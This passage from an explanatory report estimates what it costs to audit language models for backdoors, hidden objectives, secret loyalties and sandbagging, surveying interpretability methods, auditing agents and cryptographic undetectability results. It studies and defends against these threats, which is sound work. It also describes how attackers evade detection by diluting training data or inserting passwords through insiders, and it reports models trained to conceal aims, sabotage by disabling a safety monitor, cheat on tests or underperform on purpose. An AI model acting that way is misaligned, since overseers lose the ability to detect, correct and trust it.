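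Testing a million prompts would also be cheap, at about $42, and would cover far more topics, but it would produce more false alarms. The scores of the 518 groups roughly followed a bell curve. By chance, fewer than one of the 518 groups should score more than three standard deviations above the average, but about 135 should if there are 100,000 groups. The Harry Potter group scored 6.1 standard deviations above average, so it would still stand out. A group about obsession with other fictional franchises scored 2.7 and would be hard to tell apart from the false alarms.

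An auditor could combine this method with Microsoft's scanner, which looks for leaked training examples. When Haselhorst and colleagues had the Harry Potter model write 512 short texts without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and activation matching ranked that text second.

### Subtracting one model from another

An auditor who also has the original model that the suspect was fine-tuned from can run a test that takes even less compute. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran the original and fine-tuned models on the first five tokens of 10,000 random texts. They subtracted one model's middle-layer activations from the other's and averaged the difference at each token position. Comparing models this way is called model diffing.

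The average difference between the two models' activations revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the texts were unrelated to it. The researchers translated this difference into words. They also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered ordinary questions, which exaggerated what it had learned. When asked for a joke, one model fine-tuned on risky financial advice recommended high-growth stocks.

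Minder and colleagues gave this information to an AI agent and had it investigate 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. With five questions, the agent identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent without the activation differences identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions. On the running example, collecting the differences takes 2e16 FLOP and costs about 4 cents, not including the cost of running the agent.

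None of the 33 models had a secret trigger, so the result doesn't show that model diffing can find a dormant backdoor. Model diffing is also easy to evade. When the researchers mixed in one ordinary text for every fine-tuning text, the agent's average grade fell below the level that counted as identifying the broad purpose. This mixing would double an attacker's training cost, from $16 to $32 for the fine-tuning run priced earlier. It also made the planted facts take hold less firmly, especially in a small Llama model.

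Activation matching may be harder to evade in this way. Haselhorst and colleagues trained their own backdoors on 90% ordinary data and still detected them when the test prompts were close enough to the trigger.

### Sparse autoencoders

Activations are hard to read because each number helps to represent many different things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-expresses them as a combination of features, only a few of which are active on any one token. For a list of activations x, it calculates

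f = σ(W₁x + b₁) and x̂ = W₂f + b₂

where f lists the strengths of the features, x̂ is the reconstruction of x, and σ sets weak features to zero. Training adjusts the weights W and b to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

so a higher λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction. Researchers then work out what each feature means from the texts that activate it.

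The best published figures for the compute and storage this takes come from Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*. They trained more than 400 autoencoders, or over 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity penalties. These covered every layer of Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, but only three layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. Each autoencoder was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens, and the stored activations took up about 20 pebibytes (more than 20 million gigabytes).

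The autoencoder project used over 20% of the compute that trained GPT-3. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, so 20% is about 6.3e22 FLOP. Google trained the two smaller Gemma models on 2 trillion and 8 trillion tokens, which took about 4.6e23 FLOP in total. The autoencoders therefore took roughly 14% as much compute as training those two models.

Suppose the model in the running example has 80 layers and an internal width of 10,000, and each autoencoder has 131,000 features and is trained on 8 billion tokens. Training an autoencoder with M features on activations of width n takes about 12 × n × M FLOP per token. Producing the activations takes another 2N FLOP per token, but the auditor has to do this only once if they store the activations.

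| Autoencoders | FLOP | Share of training compute | Cost at $2.74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 1.7e21 | 0.14% | $3,600 |
| One for each of 80 layers | 1.2e22 | 1% | $25,000 |
| Three places in each layer, five settings each | 1.5e23 | 13% | $320,000 |

The last row is about as thorough as Gemma Scope, and its share of training compute is close to the 14% calculated above.

The cost may be falling. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares autoencoders for Qwen3-8B trained on different amounts of text. With 5 million tokens, the reconstruction preserved 98.4% of the model's predictive performance, against 98.9% with 500 million. If 5 million were enough for the running example, one layer would cost about $2. But according to the paper, good scores don't guarantee reproducible features. A second training run might find different ones, so an auditor can't conclude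 much from failing to find a suspicious feature.

Other researchers save money by training fewer autoencoders. *ScopeSAE* (2026) describes a single autoencoder that draws on several layers. Training it for a model with 1 billion parameters took 7.9 hours on one GPU. Some auditors can avoid the expense altogether, because *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides free autoencoders for every layer of seven Qwen models, the largest with 35 billion parameters. These might be good enough for auditing a fine-tuned copy of one of those models.

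### Whether autoencoders find backdoors

In *LLM Forensics* (2026), Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues trained autoencoders on models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a three-word trigger. When examples with the trigger made up 1% of an autoencoder's training data, some individual features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly.

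A real auditor wouldn't have those examples, so the researchers also trained autoencoders on text without the trigger. In layer 15 of the larger model, the best features still had F1 scores of 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German (F1 penalises both misses and false alarms). In layer 26, the best French score was 0.17. Some of these features could make the model change language, but they did not show how the trigger caused the change.

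Even this overstates what an auditor could achieve, because Antoun and colleagues used prompts containing the trigger to pick out the best features. An auditor without such prompts would have to choose from 131,000 features per layer, and a feature for writing French would not look suspicious in a bilingual model.

The team also tried a model with 24 billion parameters, but training did not converge reliably and they couldn't afford many more attempts. An auditor of a large model should therefore budget for failed runs in addition to the prices in the table.

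### Sharing the cost between audits

Normally, each new model needs a new autoencoder, and someone has to interpret its features. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) instead train one set of features on four models together and reuse it. To audit a fifth model, they run all five on the same text and fit a linear formula that predicts the new model's activations from the shared features. They then train a small autoencoder on the part of the activations that the formula fails to predict. Its features represent things the new model does that the reference models don't.

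Training the shared features took 150 million tokens. Each audit then needed 52,622 tokens to fit the formula, plus 360 transcripts of the model's answers. A new autoencoder needed 400 million tokens. If all the models were the size of the running example, the shared features would cost about $260 once and each audit about 20 cents, assuming the transcripts total 50,000 tokens. A new autoencoder would cost about $170 per model, so the shared features would be cheaper overall from the second audit on. Someone still has to interpret the features unique to each new model.

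Wu and Che tested the method on models with planted objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand. The top-ranked feature matched the planted objective in every run. On the models where they compared methods, the best matching feature ranked 12th on average with an ordinary autoencoder and 9th with one trained on the suspect model and a single reference model.

These rankings, though, came from comparing transcripts that showed the planted behaviour with transcripts that did not. An auditor must already suspect the behaviour to collect such transcripts. The atlas therefore seems better suited to explaining a suspected behaviour than to finding an unknown one.

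A behaviour shared by all the reference models will also look normal. If all four had learned the same backdoor from poisoned web pages, the auditor would see nothing unusual in a fifth model that had it too.

### Certifying a claim about a mechanism

An auditor who has found a suspicious mechanism may want to prove what it does. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, calculate how many experiments this takes. A typical claim is that a particular task depends on just a few attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. To test it, the researchers replace those heads' outputs with outputs from a different prompt and check whether the model now gives that prompt's answer. The average number of experiments needed is at least

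ln(1/α) / D*

where α is the accepted chance of certifying a false claim. D* measures how much evidence each experiment provides, on average, against the closest alternative in which the claim is false.

With α at 5%, the numerator is about 3. Suppose the claim is that replacing certain heads changes the answer more than 90% of the time. If the true rate is 95%, certifying the claim takes at least 180 experiments. If the true rate is 91%, it takes at least 5,200, because the number of experiments needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the true rate and 90%.

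He and colleagues certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits in models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, using between 32 and 45,000 experiments for each. They also used 120 to 200 queries to certify that removing one direction from the activations stops a model from refusing most harmful requests. The common shortcut of estimating the rate from 100 prompts is much less reliable. When a claim was false by half a percentage point, the shortcut accepted it 38% of the time.

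At 200 tokens per experiment, 45,000 experiments on the running example would cost about $4. Finding the heads to test would cost more. He et al. used 8 million experiments to search for candidates and estimate their success rates across all the models and tasks. The same number would cost about $680 on the running example.

Proving that no smaller set of heads would work is harder, because the auditor has to rule out every smaller set. Ruling out all pairs took 100,000 to 300,000 experiments, or about 1.8 per pair. If the running example has 6,400 heads, it has 20 million pairs, and ruling them all out at the same rate would cost about $3,100. Ruling out every set of three would cost $6.6 million, more than twice as much as training the model.

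These experiments also need prompts that activate the mechanism. An auditor could certify how a model refuses ordinary harmful requests and still miss a backdoor that bypasses refusal through a different mechanism.

### When there is no clean reference

With a new frontier model, an outside auditor may have no clean version to compare it with. This affects the methods differently:

| Method | Computing cost on the running example | Without a clean reference |
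|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Under a cent to build | Still works, but only on prompts with the trigger |
| Activation matching | $9 | Works less well with an unrelated model |
| Model diffing | 4 cents | Needs an earlier copy of the model |
| Sparse autoencoder | $3,600 per layer | Works, but gives no baseline for what is unusual |
| Feature atlas | $260 once, then 20 cents per model | Makes a new kind of model look unusual in many ways |
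| Certifying that a set of heads is enough | Up to $4, plus the search | Works, but only for a known behaviour |

Haselhorst and colleagues tested activation matching with a Llama model as the reference for two backdoored Qwen models. The nDCG fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, and the top ten groups included few or no relevant ones. A random ranking would score 0.28. A frontier model would probably be harder still, because any older reference would be less capable, and some of the mismatch would come from new abilities rather than hidden behaviours.

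Wu and Che had a similar problem when they left Qwen out of their reference models. The error in reproducing Qwen's predictions was about seven times larger than when they included it. The unexplained part contained features about emergency powers and the suspension of news media. Wu and Che say this describes Qwen relative to the four models they chose, so it isn't evidence of tampering.

A developer auditing its own model can use the copy it saved after pretraining as the reference. Minder and colleagues tried this with ten fine-tuned models, and the agent did about as well as when it had the exact version that was fine-tuned. The comparison could expose an insider who tampered with the model late in training. To catch poison in the pretraining data, the developer would need a much earlier copy, and the difference would include everything else the model had learned since.

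## What it costs to uncover a hidden objective that has no trigger

Most of the methods covered so far rely on finding something specific, such as a phrase, a fixed output or an unusual activation, but a hidden objective may involve none of these. A model that is secretly loyal to a company can favour it slightly in thousands of ordinary answers, each of which looks reasonable to an auditor who reads it in isolation.

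Collecting evidence is then easy, but the auditor has to know which answers to compare. Suppose a clean model recommends the company in 10% of relevant answers and the suspect does so in 15%. About 680 prompts per model are enough to detect the difference, by the earlier formula for comparing two rates, and cost under 60 cents on the running example. An auditor who doesn't know which company to ask about might test 10,000 candidates. To keep false alarms to about one in the whole search, the auditor needs roughly 1,950 prompts per model for each candidate, which cost about $16,000 in total.

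Someone still has to decide whether a difference is suspicious. The suspect model might recommend the company more often because its training data included newer and better reviews.

### The game that Marks and colleagues ran

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tested whether people could uncover an objective of this kind. They gave a language model the hidden aim of getting high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a model's answers during training. They first trained it on documents about flaws in reward models, then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. It also began to exploit flaws described only in the documents, so it seemed to have learned a general aim and not just a list of habits. They then trained it to conceal this aim.

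Four teams investigated the model without knowing its hidden objective. The three with access to its weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only send prompts, did not. The successful teams searched the training data, examined sparse-autoencoder features and used unusual prompts. One such prompt has the model write the user's side of the conversation, which may reveal information it has learned not to give as the assistant.

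Suppose each of the four teams had four people who worked for three eight-hour days. The teams would have spent 384 hours in total, or 128 hours per success. At $1,000 per person per day, each success would have cost $16,000.

The hours these teams spent, whatever the exact figure, don't establish how long an audit takes in general. Three of the four teams succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%. The team that failed was also the only one without the weights and data, but with one such team, we can't tell whether access or skill made the difference. The training data included documents about the flaws the model exploited, and a real attacker would try to delete those documents. The game also included no clean model, so it didn't measure how often the teams would have raised a false alarm.

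### Replacing the teams with agents

AI agents can play the same game afresh as often as researchers like, which people can't do. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) describes an agent that used chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools and won the Marks game 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its early ideas. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

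If each attempt succeeds 13% of the time, four independent attempts would include at least one success 43% of the time, so much of the gain may come from trying more often. Combining the findings is still useful, because repeated attempts alone don't show which answer is right. Anthropic also used this game while developing the agent, so the agent might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

*AuditBench* offers a broader test. Sheshadri and colleagues compared 13 sets of tools and ran their agent 16 times on each of the 56 models with each set, or 11,648 runs in all. Some of the results were:

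| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Conversations in which the model writes the user's turn, set up by a helper | 53.2% |
| Opening words forced on the model's answer, chosen by a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of automated role-play tests | 30.9% |
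| Pushing the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The averages combine very different results for different behaviours. With chat alone, the agent almost always noticed when a model cared unusually strongly about animal welfare (60 of 64 runs). In one group of models, it recognised opposition to AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs. Giving it sparse-autoencoder features raised the count to 8, because features about AI governance prompted it to ask about specific laws. Two of the tools with helpers raised the count to 15.

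### How the training affects the search

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 40,000 documents describing the behaviour, and others on 3,000 conversations demonstrating it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary conversations. They then used one of two methods to train the models not to confess. The milder method trained a model on answers that did not reveal the behaviour. The stronger method, KTO, also penalised confessions.

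The document-trained models with the milder treatment were the easiest to audit, with an average success rate of 51.3% across the tools. The conversation-trained models with the stronger treatment were the hardest, at 22.2%. On these hardest models, nine of the 12 added tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. The best tool's high average therefore comes mostly from the document-trained models. Training on documents makes a model more likely to reveal a description of itself when it continues raw text.

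An attacker can choose the type that is harder to find. Training the running example on the 6,000 conversations costs about $8 if they average 1,000 tokens each, not counting the training against confession.

Later tools have had the same difficulty. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) describes a method that isolates the main directions in which fine-tuning changed a model. The method improved substantially on earlier results for the document-trained models but stayed near the baseline for the conversation-trained ones. An auditor who doesn't know how a behaviour got into a model should probably plan for a success rate closer to 22% than to 58%.

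### Why a useful tool may not help

A tool can produce good evidence without helping the agent that uses it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, and they found three causes.

The agent never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper. The versions with a helper probably did better because they generated up to 100 varied prompts at a time, so the agent didn't have to think of them.

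Other tools distracted the agent. When it read summaries of the role-play tests, it questioned the model only about a third as often as with chat alone, and it spent half of those runs pursuing ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Pushing models towards honesty made them report faults they did not have.

The agent also failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that recognised the test cases. Its sparse-autoencoder features pointed to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Before paying for a tool, the auditor should test it with the agent on models with known behaviours.

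### The price of a run

In *AuditBench*, the agent could write up to 25,000 tokens per run. The helper and the suspect model wrote additional text, and each model also had to read what the others wrote. If this came to half a million tokens and every model was the size of the running example, one run would cost about 20 cents in computing, though a commercial provider would probably charge more.

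An audit costs more when the agent rarely succeeds, mainly because people must check more guesses. If the agent recognises a behaviour in 1 run out of 16, about 47 runs give a 95% chance of at least one success. Those runs cost about $10 in computing but produce 470 guesses, at ten per run. At ten minutes per guess, checking them all would take a person 78 hours and cost about $9,800. Many guesses would be duplicates, so the real figure should be lower. But more runs won't help if the agent never asks the right kind of question.

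In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) measured how much a person adds to an automated audit. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by disabling a safety monitor the model had been asked to repair, and mixed them with two benign versions. An automated auditor called Petri then produced about 2,100 transcripts from roughly 700 starting instructions. In Petri, one model invents a situation and plays the user, another responds, and a third grades the conversation.

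A human auditor used the results to classify all five models correctly within the two-hour limit. Petri's own report and average scores revealed only one of the three models that sabotaged. Its summaries of individual conversations nearly always identified the sabotage, but these findings were lost when Petri combined thousands of summaries into one report. The auditor found the sabotage by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

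If each conversation is 20,000 tokens long and all three of Petri's models process it, it uses 60,000 tokens. Even if each suspect needed 2,100 conversations, the computing would cost about $53 per suspect. Two hours of the auditor's time adds $250 for all five suspects, or $50 each. That is very cheap, but the saboteurs made no attempt to hide, and some stated their intentions outright. The price also excludes the work of building Petri and writing its 700 instructions.

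### How much depends on the auditor's briefing

In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) gave Petri's auditor model different background material and measured how its results changed. They used two auditor models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, to test Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, and ran 20 audits for nearly every combination. One of the behaviours they tested for was cheating on impossible coding tasks, and graders scored the cheating from 1 to 10.

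When Grok audited another copy of itself, the average cheating score was 4.8. Giving the auditor a real codebase for inspiration lowered it to 1.3. When GPT-5.6 audited Grok, giving the auditor transcripts of Grok's earlier test results raised the average from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of this increase seems to have come from the short description of the test that accompanied the transcripts, since the description alone had nearly as much effect. The increase disappeared when the researchers used another team's instructions for the same behaviour.

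The choice of auditor mattered too. With no extra material, DeepSeek scored 1.7 when GPT-5.6 audited it and 3.9 when Grok did. If a regulator set the pass mark at 3, whether DeepSeek passed would depend on which model audited it.

It is unclear which score is more accurate. The codebase may have made the auditor less inventive, or the realistic setting may have made the suspect behave better. There was no consistent effect on the two other behaviours, giving in to a user's bad suggestions and following harmful instructions. The problem is at least cheap to measure. Testing two auditor models with three kinds of briefing, with 20 runs of each combination, takes 120 runs and costs about $3 per behaviour on the assumptions above. Anyone reporting a low score should specify which auditor and briefing produced it.

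### A model that underperforms on purpose

A model that sandbags does badly on purpose, for instance to hide a dangerous ability from a safety test. An auditor sees the poor performance constantly but can easily mistake it for a lack of skill.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, had one team build models that hid their abilities and another team try to detect them. These models performed at full strength only when the prompt contained a secret password. The bad behaviour was therefore the default, which is the reverse of the usual backdoor. The password also let the researchers prove that a model had the ability it was hiding.

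A trial game with simple models took 40 person-hours. The searching team caught one of the two sandbaggers and did not accuse any of the three benign models. The final game also had two sandbaggers and three benign models, but the builders tried much harder:

- Cedar imitated the answers of a much smaller model on most tasks.
- Oak failed hacking exercises when the description of its tools used the usual four-space indentation, and did better with two spaces.
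- Baobab was benign but overused double negatives.
- Maple was benign but sometimes switched languages while reasoning.
- Yew was a small benign model with extra layers that did nothing, so it looked bigger than it was.

In the first phase, the searching team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. It mostly read transcripts and tried different prompts. It classified only Oak correctly, wrongly flagged all three benign models and judged Cedar the only model fit to deploy. Cedar's mistakes looked natural because they copied those of a real weaker model. Prompting misled the team because unrelated prompts, including Bible verses, could also improve a benign model's score.

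Linear probes for deception, trained on honest and dishonest statements, were more promising. They gave Cedar high scores on many tasks, but they also gave high scores to Baobab's double negatives, and the team did not trust them enough to act on the result.

In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It trained a model repeatedly on one correct solution to a test question, then checked whether the model improved on the whole test. Cedar improved sharply, and the team identified it. The team also cleared Maple but now wrongly cleared Oak, so it had two of the five right. It ran out of time to train Oak on a hacking exercise. When the researchers did this afterwards, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

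In the running example, training the model 50 times on a 2,000-token solution would cost 13 cents. Testing ten saved copies on 500 questions of 1,000 tokens each would cost another $2.10. At $1,000 a day, the searching team's 240 hours in the final game would cost $30,000, or $6,000 per model, not counting the time it spent preparing its methods.

Training on one example was better at removing sandbagging than at proving it. Baobab, which had hidden nothing, still improved by 10 points on a hard science test. Oak improved by much more than the 13 points that its password unlocked, so the gain is a poor measure of how much a model was holding back. This may not matter to a safety tester who only wants to know what a model can do, because they only need the improved score.

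The method needs a correct solution to the same kind of task. Training Oak on other tasks did not improve its hacking, and correct solutions are harder to write for open-ended research projects. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model that sandbags for its own reasons might resist this training better than one that sandbags unless given a password.

### Making a hidden preference easier to see

An auditor who has the original model can try to amplify whatever fine-tuning added. *Distill to Detect* (Talaei, Chinta and colleagues, 2026) did this for two small models, one with a hidden preference for owls and the other for Fanta. The preferences almost never appeared unless someone asked about animals or drinks, but they slightly changed the models' word probabilities on unrelated prompts.

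The researchers froze the original model, attached a small trainable memory to it, and trained the memory to reproduce the suspect's word probabilities on 5,000 ordinary prompts. In symbols, training minimised the average over the prompts x of

Σ_y P(y | x) × ln[P(y | x) / Q(y | x)]

where P(y | x) is the probability that the suspect gives answer y and Q(y | x) is the probability that the copy does. The memory had about 4 million adjustable numbers, compared with 3 billion in the model, so it could not copy every change. It learned the most consistent one, the preference, and lost many of the small changes that had been masking it. The copy then expressed the preference much more openly than the suspect.

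With 30 sessions per model, Petri's detection rate rose from 37% to 70% for owls and from 33% to 100% for Fanta. The *AuditBench* agent's rate rose from 13% to 30% for owls and from 17% to 67% for Fanta. If a prompt and its answer together average 500 tokens, one pass of this training on the running example takes 1.5e18 FLOP and costs about $3.

The test favoured the method in two ways. The researchers had told Petri to look for preferences, and they had planted those preferences by a process much like the one used to recover them. The method may work less well on an objective planted differently. Other kinds of copy, including ones with more adjustable numbers, learned the preference but did not make it reliably detectable.

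Another approach is to train the model to describe what it has learned. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, fine-tuned many copies of a model to have known behaviours, then trained a single add-on that made all of them report their own behaviours. The add-on worked on models not used to train it and achieved the best results so far on *AuditBench*. If it took 100 copies at $16 each, the one-off cost on the running example would be about $1,600 plus the cost of training the add-on. Each later audit would cost almost nothing, but only for models fine-tuned from the same original.

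A method published in Transformer Circuits Thread, an online interpretability journal, may also substitute for the training data that helped people win the Marks game. It translates a model's activations into sentences. Agents with these translations were better than other agents at auditing a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without its training data.

### Loyalty to one person

A secretly loyal model serves a principal: a person, a company or a country. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built a hard case with no password. They trained Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to encourage political violence or sabotage, but only when a user already held extreme views and acting on them would help one particular politician. The models did this in about 70% of conversations that met both conditions, and in at most 1% when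 the beneficiary was a different politician.

The researchers tested five prompting techniques on these three models and a fourth variant. None of 1,800 answers revealed the loyalty when the auditor did not know the politician's name, even if the auditor knew what kind of user triggered it. When the auditor knew the name, each technique succeeded between 0% and 17% of the time, and asking directly worked best overall, at 7% to 17%.

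A large developer could probably afford to test every combination of principal and condition, as Lamerton and Roger suggest, although they consider a broad search computationally prohibitive. Testing 10,000 principals under 50 conditions, with 20 Petri runs for each combination, takes 10 million runs. At 60,000 tokens per run, the search costs about $250,000 on the running example, a tenth of the cost of training it.

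A cheaper search would be to ask the model about each principal 30 times. At 500 tokens per exchange, this would cost $63 for 10,000 principals. If a question about the right principal reveals the loyalty 10% of the time, 30 questions have a 96% chance of revealing it at least once. However, when Lamerton and Roger diluted the training data with ordinary conversations, direct questions revealed the loyalty at most 3% of the time. At 3%, 30 questions would miss it in 40% of cases. People would also have to check the false alarms, which would cost about $3,100 at the error rate of one in 1,000 assumed earlier.

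Neither search works if the principal isn't on the list. A list of ten thousand names might cover the world's prominent politicians and companies, but it wouldn't include an unknown employee who made the model loyal to themselves.

If a loyalty is triggered by a password, the model has a backdoor again, and some of the earlier methods become useful. The table compares these methods on a loyalty that affects many ordinary answers and on one that has no effect until the password appears.

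| Method | Computing cost on the running example | Without a password | With a password |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing agent | 20 cents a run | Useful, but weak if the condition is narrow | Very unlikely to find it |
| Amplifying the preference | $3 | Promising in small models | Untested |
| Activation differences | 4 cents | Useful, but easy to evade | Untested |
| Activation matching | $9 | Useful if the test prompts cover the topic | Finds topics better than arbitrary strings |
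| Microsoft's scanner | 34 cents to $31 | No recurring string to find | Useful if the model leaks its training examples |
| BAIT | $42 | Needs a fixed output | Needs a fixed output |
| Reading a trigger from the weights | One reusable run of the original model | No trigger to find | Useful unless the attacker trained against it |

The last method needs the original model from which the suspect model was fine-tuned. According to *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, the auditor runs the original once and can reuse the result for every suspect model derived from it. Training a suspect model to evade the method does not weaken its backdoor.

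A password may also make a loyalty cheaper to insert. Lamerton and Roger used fewer than 900 examples to plant a simple backdoor, in which a set phrase made the model declare its love for the politician. Their narrow loyalty took about 60,000 conversations. At 1,000 tokens per example, that is roughly $1 of training on the running example for the backdoor and $100 for the narrow loyalty. Part of the difference comes from the backdoor's simpler reply, so a password that unlocked flexible, strategic loyalty would probably cost more than $1. The attacker would also need a way to get the password into the model's prompts after release. An insider could add it to the standing instructions that the model receives with every request.

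## Hidden behaviours that no feasible budget can find

In some models, a hidden behaviour would escape an audit even with better tools or a larger budget. Cryptographers have proved that an attacker can plant certain backdoors using little computing, while detecting them would take an infeasible amount. The proofs depend on assumptions like those behind everyday encryption, and most of them cover models much simpler than a modern chatbot.

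### Backdoors that no efficient test detects

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a program for approving loans. The program does well on the bank's tests, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it tell any applicant which small details to change so that the program approves the loan.

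Their first result is that the company can hide such a backdoor in any classifier. With only black-box access and no key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the tampered classifier differs from the original. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography relies on them. But *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone who can read the weights can easily find this backdoor.

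The second result holds even if the auditor can see everything, including the weights and the training data. It covers two simple kinds of network, random Fourier feature networks and random ReLU networks. Both have a single hidden layer of random numbers that training leaves unchanged.

Detecting a backdoor in one of these networks means distinguishing tampered networks from untampered ones. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a fast detector for backdoors in the first kind of network would let someone solve lattice problems, which involve finding short vectors in a grid with many dimensions. New encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers rely on these problems being hard. A fast detector for backdoors in the second kind would let someone solve the planted clique problem, which involves finding a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random graph (a set of points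 with random links between them). Nobody has proved that either problem is hard, but a fast detector would be a major breakthrough in mathematics as well as in auditing.

"Fast" and "efficient" here mean that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The theorems therefore don't give a cost in dollars, but cryptography suggests the scale. Designers often choose keys so that the best known attack takes about 2¹²⁸ operations, or 3.4 × 10³⁸. That is about 280 trillion times the compute used to train the running example, and it would cost $7 × 10²⁰ on rented H100s. If planting the backdoor took three days' work at $1,000 a day, the attack would cost over 10¹⁷ times as much as planting the backdoor.

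Goldwasser and colleagues call their white-box result a proof of concept because developers normally train the random numbers that a network starts with. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) adds that one of the two white-box backdoors gives its owner no real advantage, since someone without the key can manipulate the network even more effectively.

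Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger result for some deep networks. The first layer must be random and fixed, and it must compress n input numbers into m numbers, where m is less than n. Later layers must roughly preserve distances. Even with unlimited computing, an auditor of such a network can barely do better than guessing whether someone tampered with it. The auditor's advantage over guessing is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, so the limit is about 1% if n is 10,000 times m. In their small demonstration, n was 784 and m was 256, which gives a limit of 57%, so the theorem guarantees little at that size. The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that produce almost the same output, which is not the kind of backdoor an auditor of chatbots worries about.

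### A game in which the defender sees the trigger

These theorems concern an auditor who has only the model. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier job, which is to look at one particular input as it arrives and decide whether it sets off a backdoor. They define the job as a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

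1. The attacker chooses a clean function f from an agreed class of functions, and also chooses how often each ordinary input occurs.
2. A random draw from the ordinary inputs determines the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on the trigger, but it may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of ordinary inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random input or f* with the trigger. The defender can inspect the function completely and must work out which pair it is.

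The attacker knows the defender's method in advance. A defender who guesses wins half the time.

The random draw in step 2 makes defence possible. Suppose the class contains every function that answers 1 on exactly one of about a million inputs and 0 on the rest. If the attacker could see the trigger before choosing f, they could pick an f that answers 1 on the trigger and an f* that answers 1 on some other random input instead. Whether given f or f*, the defender would receive a function with its 1 in a random place, together with an unrelated random input, and could only guess which function it was.

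Under the real rules, the attacker has to choose f first, so f almost certainly doesn't give the trigger a 1. To change the answer there, the attacker must choose the f* that does. The defender can then flag any input that gets a 1. A clean function gives a random input a 1 about once in a million times, so the defender almost always wins.

### With unlimited computing, defending is about as hard as learning

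How well the defender can do depends on how flexible the class is. The VC dimension, d, measures this flexibility as the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. In the example above, d is 1 because for any single input the class contains a function that gives it a 1 and another that gives it a 0, but no function gives a 1 to two inputs.

Christiano and colleagues show that a defender with unlimited computing can win with a probability of up to

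max(1/2, 1 − c × d × ε)

where c stays within fixed limits. The defender therefore wins reliably only if ε is much smaller than 1/d. The VC dimension also determines how many examples it takes to learn a function from the class, so in this sense defending is about as hard as learning.

The winning strategy uses learning directly. The defender collects the suspect function's answers on m random inputs and trains a new function on them. If m is about 1/(5ε), the sample probably includes none of the inputs that the attacker changed, so the new function resembles the clean one. The defender does this r times and takes a majority vote. If the vote disagrees with the suspect on the given input, the defender flags it. The chance of a wrong verdict is at most about

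3d/m + ½ × e^(−r/200)

On the running example, this defence would cost roughly $6 billion in training compute. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a post from the research centre where Christiano and colleagues did this work, puts the VC dimension of a neural network close to its number of parameters, which here is 100 billion. Reducing the first term to 5% takes 60 samples per parameter, or 6 trillion, and reducing the second to 1% takes about 800 copies. If one token counts as one sample and each copy is as large as the original, training all the copies takes 2.9e27 FLOP, which is 2,400 times the model's own training compute. The defender would then have to run all 800 copies on every prompt.

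This estimate could be too low, because it assumes that ordinary training works as well as the learning method in the proof, which takes exponential time. It could also be much too high, since neural networks usually learn from far less data than their VC dimension suggests. The guarantee also requires the attacker to have changed the model's behaviour on no more than about one input in 30 trillion. A secret six-word phrase is easily rare enough, but a trigger that users sometimes type by accident is too common.

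### With limited computing, it depends on the class

Christiano and colleagues then require the defender to be efficient. If an efficient algorithm can learn a class from random examples, an efficient defender can protect that class with the same voting method.

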